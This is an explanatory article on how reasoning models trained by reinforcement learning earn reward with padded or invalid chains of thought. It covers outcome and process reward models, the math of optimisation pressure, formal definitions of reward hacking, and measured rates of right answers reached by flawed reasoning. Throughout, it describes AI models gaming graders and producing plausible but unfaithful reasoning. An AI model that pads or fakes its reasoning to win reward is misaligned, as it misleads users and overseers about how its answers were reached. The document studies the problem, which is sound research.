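# How reasoning models earn reward with padded or unsound reasoning, under outcome and process supervision

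## What do outcome and process rewards measure, and what counts as gaming them?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers build such models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may depend on the final answer alone (outcome supervision) or on the steps that lead to it (process supervision). Neither score measures good reasoning directly, because a model can reach a right answer through a bad argument, and a grader can approve a step that is unsound or useless.

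### Sample, score, make the high scorers likelier

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It produces a response by drawing one token after another from these probabilities, so its response to the same problem will usually differ each time. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, the general term in reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The text the policy writes before its final answer is the chain of thought.

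The simplest form of reinforcement learning on such a model is expert iteration. In one version, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, sampled 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right final answer, and adjusted the model's parameters to make the kept text more probable. They then sampled again from the adjusted model. Other algorithms weigh responses more finely but use the same loop, which doesn't specify how the policy should reason.

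The outcome reward for a response $s$ to a problem $q$ is a single number: $R(q,s) = 1$ if the final answer passes the check, and 0 otherwise. For a process reward, someone first has to cut the response into steps $s_1, \dots, s_K$, often at line breaks. Each step then gets its own score $r_k$, which depends on the problem, the earlier steps and the step itself. Training can use both. In the notation of Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, slightly simplified, it raises the average of

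$$R(q,s) + \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k - \beta \log \frac{\pi(s \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid q)}$$

over problems and sampled responses. Here $\pi(s \mid q)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid q)$ is its probability under a fixed reference model, typically the policy as it stood before this training. The last term is a charge for drifting away from the reference, and $\beta$ sets its size. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the step scores count; at zero only the answer matters.

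The two rewards also differ in credit assignment, the rule that divides the reward for a response among its steps or tokens. An outcome reward arrives once, at the end, and does not show which step deserved it, whereas a process reward is attached to a particular step.

### One problem, four responses

Suppose a policy is given the problem "A jar holds 64 marbles, and 16 of them are red. What fraction of the marbles is red, in lowest terms?" The answer is 1/4. The policy might write any of the following.

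- Sound: "Red marbles make up 16/64 of the jar. Dividing top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4. Answer: 1/4."
- Padded: "The question asks for a fraction. A fraction compares a part with a whole. The whole is 64 marbles. The part is the 16 red ones. Red marbles make up 16/64 of the jar. Fractions can often be simplified. Dividing top and bottom by 16 gives 1/4. One quarter is less than one, as it should be. Answer: 1/4."
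- Right answer, invalid step: "Red marbles make up 16/64 of the jar. There is a 6 above the line and a 6 below it, so strike both out. Answer: 1/4."
- Fluent but wrong: "There are 16 red marbles and 64 − 16 = 48 others. The fraction that is red is therefore 16/48. Dividing top and bottom by 16 gives 1/3. Answer: 1/3."

Striking out the sixes happens to work for 16/64. With 26 red marbles, it would turn 26/64 into 2/4, but the right answer is 13/32. The response that ends in 1/3 has correct arithmetic but compares the number of red marbles with the number of other marbles instead of the total in the jar.

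### The graders

A rule-based answer checker extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored one; for programming problems, it runs tests on the code. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on the output of such a checker. The checker gives a reward of 1 to the first three marble responses and 0 to the last, and it would give the same rewards if the chains of thought were blank. However, it needs an answer key, and many questions do not have one.

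An outcome reward model (ORM) predicts whether a solution reaches the right answer, so it can grade problems that have no answer key. Its training data are sampled solutions that an answer checker has marked right or wrong. The solution that strikes out the sixes is therefore a positive example in this data. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the automatic marking used for their own ORM misgrades solutions that reach the right answer by incorrect reasoning.

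A process reward model (PRM) is a trained model that scores each step of a solution. What its scores mean depends on where its training labels came from. Lightman and colleagues used human labels. Their PRM800K dataset has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 mathematics problems. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. The labelling instructions define a neutral step as correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also makes progress towards the solution. For most of the dataset, labellers stopped at the first negative step. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark only the first major mistake in each solution, then counted every step before it as correct and everything from there on as incorrect.

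The neutral label in effect marks padding, meaning text that lengthens a chain of thought without helping to reach or establish the answer. *VersaPRM* (2025) has a similar middle label, "OK", for steps that are correct but redundant, including encouragement such as "Good job!". Early in their project, when solutions were built one approved step at a time, Lightman and colleagues saw some solutions get stuck in endless runs of neutral steps. But when they turned step labels into scores, they counted neutral as positive, so the scores lost the labellers' distinction between useful and idle steps.

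Step labels can also be produced without human annotators. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate this, a second model (the "completer") writes $N$ continuations of the solution from the end of that step. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. Suppose the wrong marble response is cut off after its first sentence, which correctly states that 48 marbles are not red. If six of eight continuations from there reach the correct answer of 1/4, the soft label is 6/8 = 0.75 and the hard label is 1.

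People who mark steps judge whether each step is right, while continuations measure how likely a solution is to reach the right answer from that point. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, call these labels "correctness" and "value", and point out that a logically correct step need not make the right answer more likely. An incorrect step can also have a high value. Striking out the sixes is invalid, but a continuation that starts after that step already has the right answer, 1/4. A PRM trained on value labels therefore estimates the same quantity as an ORM applied to an unfinished solution.

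A language-model judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another model's response. It usually writes a critique first, then derives a score from it. The prompt may include a reference answer or a list of criteria. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) describes prompts that ask for a verdict on the whole chain, the location of the first error, or a judgement on one step. A judge can therefore supply either an outcome reward or a process reward. A human grader can do the same, but human time costs far more, so human judgement mostly enters training indirectly, through labels.

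The table gives what each grader would pay if it worked as its designers intended.

| Grader | Sound | Padded | Sixes struck out | Fluent, ends in 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ORM | high | high | high | low |
| PRM, steps marked by people | high | high on every step | low at the striking-out | low at 16/48 |
| PRM, continuations counted | high | high on every step | high | falls at 16/48 |
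| Judge or human asked about the answer only | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Judge or human asked about the reasoning | pass | pass, unless told to mark down idle steps | fail | fail |

The last column is the least certain. Only the checker is sure to reject 1/3, because it has the answer key. Each of the others must detect that 48 is the wrong denominator or be given the answer.

How padding affects a response's score depends on how the PRM's step scores are combined. Suppose the sound response has two steps and the padded one has eight, not counting the answer lines, and every step scores 0.95. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, which gives 0.90 for the sound response and 0.66 for the padded one, so their method favors fewer steps. Wang and colleagues rank solutions by their lowest step score, so the two responses tie. Adding the scores, as the training formula does, gives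 1.9 for the sound response and 7.6 for the padded one.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares how easily PRMs and programmatic checks can be gamed. It argues that RLVR had removed gaming at the level of outcomes, and that a PRM, being a learned verifier, makes it possible again at the level of steps. That is fair to say of the answer, provided the check is sound, but it is too generous to RLVR about the reasoning, because the checker gives full reward to a correct answer reached by wrongly striking out the sixes.

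### Choosing with a reward model, and training against it

A reward model can be used to select responses or to train a policy. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes $N$ responses, the reward model scores them, and the user keeps the top one, which leaves the policy unchanged. Training repeatedly samples responses from the policy and uses their scores to adjust it. Wang and colleagues did both, calling selection "verification" and training "reinforcement learning". Lightman and colleagues did only selection, and "process supervision" in their paper refers to the labels used to train the reward model. They counted a selected solution as a success if its final answer was right, so their evaluation would also have accepted unsound solutions with right answers, such as the one with the struck-out sixes.

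The difference between selecting responses with a reward model and training against it matters because every learned grader scores some bad responses too highly. Suppose the reward model overrates an odd kind of text that the policy writes once in 10,000 responses. In best-of-16 selection, that text will appear among the samples for about 0.16% of problems. A training run that samples 100,000 responses will produce it about ten times at that initial rate, and each time the update makes it more probable, so the next batch contains more of it. Good results in selection are therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to train against.

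### Valid, faithful, or merely readable

Reasoning is valid when each step follows from what precedes it and the steps together establish the answer. By this definition, the sound and the padded marble responses pass, and the other two fail. Graders could still disagree about striking out the sixes, because the resulting equation, 16/64 = 1/4, is true. A grader that checks each equation separately will accept the step, while one that checks whether striking out the sixes justifies the result will reject it. Lee and Hockenmaier found that "validity" is used to mean either that a step's calculation is correct or that earlier steps entail it. They also found a weaker usage, which requires only that a step not contradict earlier ones.

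They treat usefulness as a separate property, and a common test for redundancy is to delete a step and check whether the reasoning gets worse. Deleting six of the eight steps in the padded response leaves the sound response. The test doesn't always give a clear answer. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a truism from a science dataset, that a part of something is present in that something, which one group of annotators marked as a necessary step and another as unnecessary.

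Reasoning is faithful when the written steps reflect what produced the model's answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a faithful response as one in which the problem influences the answer through the chain of thought. In an unfaithful response, the problem also influences the answer directly, bypassing the text. The sound marble response could be unfaithful, because 16/64 is a stock example and a model might recall that it equals 1/4, then write two valid steps that played no part in reaching the answer. The response that strikes out the sixes could be a faithful record of a bad method. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) therefore lists validity and faithfulness as separate targets for evaluation.

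No one can settle faithfulness by reading. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes an observational definition, on which the written chain only has to match the correct one, from a stronger definition by intervention: alter an intermediate step and see whether the answer moves with it. Change 16/64 to 32/64 in the sound response and let the model carry on. If it now writes 1/2, the written step was doing work; if it still writes 1/4, the answer came from somewhere else. (The word also has an unrelated and more common use, for text that is consistent with its source or with earlier steps. Here it always means the link between the text and what produced the answer.)

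Readable reasoning can have neither property. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses "plausibility" for the appearance of coherence and logical consistency, whether or not the underlying reasoning is valid. The response that ends in 1/3 is highly plausible in this sense. A grader that has no answer key and judges only the text can easily reward plausibility instead of the other two properties.

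### When earning reward becomes gaming it

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. Gao and colleagues similarly describe it as learning to produce high-reward outputs that do not fulfil the intended objective. A model can hack a reward without intending to. Because the same response can be a hack under one purpose but not another, applying the definition requires stating what the reward was for.

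Striking out the sixes is not a hack if the developer wants only correct answers to a fixed list of problems. But if the developer wants reasoning that a reader can rely on, or a method that still works with 26 red marbles instead of 16, then training that makes such responses more common raises the reward without achieving the developer's purpose. Padding is a hack only where it increases reward. It does so when step scores are summed, but not under a plain answer check, where the padded response earns the same reward as the sound one. The response that ends in 1/3 becomes a hack if persuasive wording can get it past a grader.

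Papers use "false positive" for two of these failures, which causes confusion. A flawed-correct solution has the right final answer but invalid reasoning, like the struck-out sixes. A false acceptance occurs when a grader passes a wrong or empty response. Lightman and colleagues use "false positive" both ways in one paper. In the main text it means a solution with the right answer and incorrect reasoning, while in the appendix it heads a group of wrong solutions that their PRM wrongly accepted. One of those solutions, to a problem about two bags of coloured balls, is orderly except for a miscount by a factor of two.

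## Why does optimisation find reasoning that only looks sound?

The training objective in the previous section has an exact solution, which shows what each kind of reward does to unsound reasoning. Take a single problem $q$ and let $R(q,s)$ stand for the whole reward of a response, including any step scores. Averaged over the policy's responses, the log-ratio in the penalty term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the policy and the reference model. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. The policy that maximises average reward minus $\beta$ times this divergence is

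$$\pi^*(s \mid q) = \frac{1}{Z(q)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s \mid q)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(q,s)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(q)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof takes one line: the objective equals $\beta \log Z(q)$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, and that divergence is never negative and vanishes only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, call this reweighting exponential tilting and describe it as an idealised form of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here.)

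### Two chains, one answer

Divide the formula for one response $a$ by the formula for another, $b$, and $Z(q)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid q)}{\pi^*(b \mid q)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b \mid q)} \, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(q,a) - R(q,b)}{\beta}\right).$$

An outcome reward is the same for every chain that ends in the right answer. The exponential is then 1, so valid and invalid chains keep the ratio they had before training. Suppose the reference model reaches the right answer by a valid chain in 30% of its responses and by an invalid one in 10%, and gets the rest wrong. With $\beta = 0.02$, training lowers the probability of each wrong response by a factor of $e^{50}$ relative to each right one, so wrong answers almost disappear. Valid chains then rise to 75% of responses and flawed-correct solutions to 25%, still a ratio of 3 to 1. The reward on this question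 does not favour valid chains over invalid ones, although learning across many questions can favour valid methods.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes responses with tied scores as equivalence classes. A grader compresses many properties of a response into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score. A process reward is meant to break the tie, but it favours whichever response the grader scores higher, even if the reasoning is invalid. Suppose a grader scores polished invalid chains 0.1 higher than valid ones. With $\beta = 0.02$, optimisation shifts the ratio of valid to invalid chains by a factor of $e^{5} \approx 148$, from 3 to 1 to about 1 to 49. The result depends heavily on $\beta$.

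| $\beta$ | Factor for a gap of 0.1 | Valid to invalid, from 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 1 to 2.5 |
| 0.02 | 148 | 1 to 49 |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 1 to 7,342 |

The same amplification helps when the grader is right. At $\beta = 0.02$, if the grader scores valid chains 0.1 higher than invalid ones, the ratio of valid to invalid chains rises from 3:1 to about 445:1. But if it scores invalid chains only 0.022 higher, the ratio falls to about 1:1.

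Optimisation can make invalid chains more common even when the grader scores them lower on average, because the optimum depends on the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$, not the average score. Suppose the grader gives every valid chain 0.9 and 99% of invalid chains 0.5, but gives the other 1% a score of 1.0 because it overrates their style. Invalid chains then average about 0.5. At $\beta = 0.02$, their share of right answers still rises from 25% to 33%, and nearly all of them are now in the overrated style, which began at 0.25% of right answers. The optimum therefore depends less on the grader's typical accuracy than on its largest overestimates, weighted by how often the reference model writes such text.

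### Is any imperfect reward safe?

These numbers assume a grader with a particular fault. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked more generally when an imperfect reward, or proxy, is safe to optimise by any route. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. They call the two rewards hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

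$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if moving from some policy $\pi'$ in the set to another policy $\pi$ in the set raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If the set has no such pair, the rewards are unhackable on it.

In the marble problem, whether the proxy is hackable depends on which policies are in the set. Let the true reward be 1 for a valid response that ends in 1/4 and 0 otherwise, and let the proxy be the answer checker. Suppose the set has only three policies, which always write the sound response, the struck-out sixes, and the wrong answer of 1/3, respectively. The checker gives them 1, 1 and 0, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The two rewards never rank a pair in opposite orders, so the checker is unhackable on this set. It becomes hackable if the set also includes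 policies that mix responses, as language models do. For example, a policy that writes the sound response half the time and 1/3 the other half averages 0.5 on both rewards. The policy that always strikes out the sixes scores higher than this on the checker but has a lower true reward.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers every case of this kind. If the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy together with every small change to its probabilities, then two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the rewards is the same for every policy. This is because average reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, and two linear functions that do not increase in exactly the same direction will disagree about some small step. The result still holds for the set of policies that score close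 to the proxy's maximum, because that set also contains an open set.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Text generation satisfies both if there is a maximum length and the state is all the text so far. The assumption that the set of policies contains an open set is more doubtful. A network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only a small fraction of all possible policies, because possible texts vastly outnumber parameters, and that fraction need not contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that an informative unhackable proxy exists for some infinite sets without an open set, but not for others. They also prove that one always exists for finite sets, a result that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all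 lie on one line. (With only two policies they always do, and any reward that distinguishes the two either matches the true ranking or reverses it.) Even when an unhackable proxy exists, a given answer checker or PRM may not be one.

The definition is also very strict, because a single misordered pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if no training run would ever go from one to the other. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and found that optimisation led to hacking in five.

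*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under the reference policy, but the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy in the earlier example, which gives 1 for a valid right answer, 1.1 for a polished invalid one and 0 for a wrong one, is hackable by this definition too. Its correlation with true reward on the reference model's own responses is 0.77, which would reassure many developers, but optimising it cuts valid right answers from 30% of responses to 2% at $\beta = 0.02$, and to none without a drift penalty.

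The plain outcome reward is harder to classify. With the drift penalty, right answers with valid chains clearly improve, from 30% to 75%. Without the penalty, every policy that always reaches the right answer earns the same reward, whether all of its chains are valid or none are.

### Ties and the policy cliff

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) builds a theory on such ties. Xu uses "spurious reasoning" for a right answer that follows a chain of thought which is logically flawed or did not cause the answer. Xu splits the true reward in two, $R_{\mathrm{true}} = R_{\mathrm{train}} + R_{\mathrm{missing}}$, where $R_{\mathrm{train}}$ rewards the answer and $R_{\mathrm{missing}}$ would reward a valid and faithful process. Xu proves that a policy optimal for $R_{\mathrm{train}}$ is not optimal for $R_{\mathrm{true}}$ if, at some point it actually reaches, there is a next token that is just as good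 for the answer and better than the policy's average for the process. In the marble problem, that point comes after "Red marbles make up 16/64 of the jar." Dividing by 16 and striking out the sixes both lead to 1/4, so a policy that sometimes strikes out the sixes could improve its process without making its answer worse.

The proposition is correct, but it proves less than the phrase "formal account of spurious reasoning" suggests. It shows that an outcome reward permits spurious reasoning, but whether training produces it depends on factors outside the proof. A policy that always divides by 16 is also optimal for $R_{\mathrm{train}}$, and nothing in the proof favours one policy over the other. Xu suggests informally that a model may discover a "low-effort strategy" of guessing the answer first and justifying it afterwards, but effort is not part of the reward.

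Xu also shows that when two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make either of them the unique best choice. The best policy can therefore jump from one way of reasoning to another when the reward barely moves, which is the "cliff" of the title. A slight bias in a grader or a small bonus for good format could be enough to cause the jump. Xu points out that the drift penalty also breaks ties, towards the policy closest to the starting model. By the tilting formula, the penalty then keeps the ratio of valid to invalid chains at its starting value of 3 to 1 but doesn't improve it. The penalty also makes the ratio change gradually as the reward changes. At $\beta = 0.02$, a reward advantage of 0.001 for invalid chains lowers the ratio only to about 2.85 to 1.

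One of the theory's assumptions that fits language models badly is the discount factor, under which a reward that arrives $t$ tokens later counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its value, with $\gamma$ below 1. If the whole reward comes with the final answer and $\gamma = 0.999$, a correct chain of 100 tokens is worth 0.90 and one of 200 tokens 0.82. Correct chains of different lengths therefore have different values, although Xu treats them as equally optimal. Their values are equal if $\gamma = 1$, as in the objective used here, but then the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in Xu's stability bounds is infinite. A cap on length would probably repair the argument, since a finite text can accumulate only a finite change in reward.

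Even with $\gamma$ below 1, the bounds can be too loose to use. Xu proves that a bonus for randomness, with weight $\alpha$, keeps the policy from jumping when the reward changes slightly. At each step, the total variation distance between the policies for two rewards is at most the largest change in reward divided by $2\alpha(1-\gamma)$. For $\alpha = 0.02$, $\gamma = 0.999$ and a change of 0.001, that limit is 25, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. The limit is so high because it allows for the change to recur at every token.

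The assumption of an exact optimum matters more. Leaving the discount aside, a token is optimal in this theory if a perfect continuation from it could still reach the right answer. Even the mistaken 16/48 would be optimal, provided the policy could notice the error and correct it later. Real policies make mistakes, and training favours the openings from which they succeed more often. This presumably helps valid methods on most problems, but on the marble problem it could favour striking out digits if the policy makes more mistakes in dividing by 16.

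Xu concedes that the theory describes the true optimum, leaves out the noise of real training, and lacks systematic empirical validation. The paper reports one controlled experiment, on a 72-billion-parameter model that processes text and images. Xu trained it against separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts, then repeated the training with a slightly modified safety reward model. Scores on safety and human-value benchmarks shifted considerably. But Xu does not quantify the modification and compares only single trained models, so ordinary variation between runs could account for part of the shift. The experiment didn't test whether any reasoning was valid.

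### How far does the true reward fall?

The theory so far concerns optima. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens on the way there. Human judgement would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human and called its score the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons between responses, trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

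$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall, while the proxy's own score keeps rising. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-$N$ selection and at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ for reinforcement learning. They had chosen the best-of-$N$ form from data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $N = 60{,}000$.

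If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for lucky noise, but more optimisation would still always raise the gold reward. With a noise variance a quarter that of the gold reward, for example, 80% of each gain in the proxy would be a gain in the gold reward. Since the gold reward in fact declined, Gao, Schulman and Hilton conclude that the noise must have had a different form or that there was some other kind of error. A grader that systematically overrates a certain style of reasoning would be an error of that other kind.

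They also varied the drift penalty. In their runs, the penalty didn't change how much gold reward a policy had at a given distance from the start. It only made the policy settle sooner, much like early stopping, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better gold scores. The gold scores of policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance from the start.

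These curves come from models of the GPT-3 generation and general instruction prompts, but their shape has held up outside that setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted there too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Adding a correction for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

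Aouad and colleagues added the amount of training data. They had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them, and evaluated up to 8,192 responses per prompt, both by best-of-$N$ selection and by applying the tilting formula to the sampled responses directly. Their theory puts a ceiling on the gain in true reward:

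$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, $M$ the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ the spread of true reward among responses, and $p$ the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The number of comparisons sets the ceiling because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ random draws from a bell curve improves only with $\sqrt{\log m}$. A developer has to square the number of comparisons to raise that ceiling by about 40%. Once $K$ exceeds roughly $\log(pM)$, further optimisation brings no gain and may lead to over-optimisation.

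In the experiments, the peak gold reward grew about as slowly as predicted. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variance for the smallest proxy, against 57% for a straight line in $M$, though a curve in plain $\log M$ did almost as well at 99.0%. The theory explains less about unsound reasoning. It treats the true rewards of different responses as independent, so no shared feature, such as a confident tone, can distort the proxy's scores for many responses at once. It also explains why gains run out but not why the true reward then falls, because the proof that the ceiling is within reach assumes the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimising such an estimate never lowers the true reward on average.

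### The size of the error, and the odds of finding it

None of these results measures how much more reward a real grader gives to polished invalid reasoning than to valid reasoning, which is the number most needed for the tilting formula. Even a small gap matters. At $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.11 cancels a 3-to-1 lead for valid chains, and at a lower $\beta$ a smaller gap is enough. A useful test of a grader would have to detect grading errors of that size, both in the text the model writes before training and in the text that training will make common. Gold-reward curves cannot replace such a test, because the gold reward scores whole responses without checking whether the steps are valid.

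The other unknown is whether training reaches the optimum. Suppose the reference model writes a kind of empty but impressive argument once in a billion responses, and the grader overrates it by 0.5. At $\beta = 0.02$ the formula multiplies its odds by $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, so at the optimum it is 72 times as common as everything else combined. But a run that samples 100,000 responses at the initial rate has only one chance in 10,000 of producing it, and training can't reinforce text that the policy never produces. Training may still reach the optimum gradually, because each update also changes the probability of similar text, which the formula leaves out. This requires a path of intermediate responses, each common enough to be sampled and each scoring a little higher than the last. Only experiments can show whether a particular policy and grader have such a path.

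## How can a right answer earn full reward for invalid reasoning?

Language models already reach right answers through invalid reasoning before any reinforcement learning, so under an outcome reward this reasoning does not have to develop gradually. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model prompted with only a few worked examples, made at least one reasoning error in 14% of the school maths problems it answered correctly. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues used that figure as a baseline in the first systematic measurement of how the error rate depends on what training rewards.

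Researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model in several ways on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For each trained model, annotators read solutions that reached the right answer on 200 problems and looked for the first major mistake. The process-supervised models in the table below were trained to imitate human-written solutions that showed every step. Each model wrote 96 solutions per problem and chose one by majority vote on the answer or with a reward model.

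| Training | Choice among 96 | Wrong answers | Right answers with a reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration on final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Imitation of human solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Expert iteration on final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Expert iteration on ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |

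The low end of each range counts only errors that both annotators marked, and the high end counts errors that either marked.

One problem asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model trained on final answers correctly worked out six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and answered 12. Because the answer is right, this solution earns full reward under outcome supervision.

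The two kinds of supervision gave almost the same rate of wrong answers but different rates of right answers with unsound reasoning. The ranges overlap widely, and the table doesn't show that outcome training made reasoning worse. Uesato and colleagues did not grade the reasoning of the prompted model that the first row started from, so a large part of that row's 19.8% may have been there before training. For the model that imitated human solutions, they measured reasoning before and after adding expert iteration on final answers. Wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while reasoning errors went from 11.4% to 12.1%, which is not a significant change. That is roughly what the tilting formula predicts for a reward that treats all right answers alike.

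More surprisingly, the ORM agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with answer labels, the only labels it was trained on, just 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, and they expect outcome and process supervision to differ more in other fields.

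### Six kinds of flawed-correct solution

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how models reach right answers through wrong reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 9,000 maths problems with a plain outcome reward. They then collected four solutions to each of 170 problems from four benchmarks, mostly of competition level. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of failure types, and four human annotators revised it and classified the solutions.

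| Kind | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | 34 | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x \neq 0$; the solution is $x = 2$, so no harm follows |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Strikes out the sixes in 16/64 and gets 1/4 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | 21 | Finds that $n^2 + n$ is even for $n = 1, 2, 3$ and concludes that it is even for every $n$ |
| Miracle Steps | 21 | After some confused steps, writes the correct $x = 1003$ with no justification |
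| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral; the largest possible area does belong to an equilateral one |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds $x = -5$ instead of 5, but the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ |

These counts add up to 131. In a separate comparison of human and Gemini verdicts, the annotators judged the reasoning to be flawed in 152 of the model's 403 right answers (38%).

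That rate depends on a strict standard. Many teachers would accept the division by $x$, which one added line would repair, but the struck-out sixes can't be repaired. Numerical coincidences and Miracle Steps, where the written argument gives the answer no support, make up 43 of the 131, about a third.

It can be hard to spot when invalid reasoning reaches the right answer by coincidence. In one of the paper's problems, a procedure reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model should have undone eighteen operations, three for each round, but it counted each operation as a round and undid only six, which is two full rounds. Its answer, (−7, −1), is still correct because two rounds always return a point to where it was, so undoing two rounds gives the same result as undoing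 six. With five rounds, the same method would have given (−7, 1) instead of the correct answer, (7, 3).

### Does the model remember the answer?

Miracle Steps need a different explanation, because the solution contains no method that could have worked by luck. Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could find the answer without reasoning. They made it write only a final answer and listed its 64 likeliest answers using beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each token. The list included the right answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. It included the right answer for 83% of problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flawed solution that reached the right answer.

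The study infers that the model had probably memorised many of these answers before this training. It argues against three other explanations. The problems aren't easy, since the model solves under 20% of the competition-level ones on a single attempt with full reasoning. The answers are hard to guess, because AIME (an American competition) has integer answers from 0 to 999 and OlympiadBench answers include formulas and functions. And if the model mainly relied on rough estimation, the right answer should appear on the list less often for OlympiadBench than for AIME, but the rates are similar.

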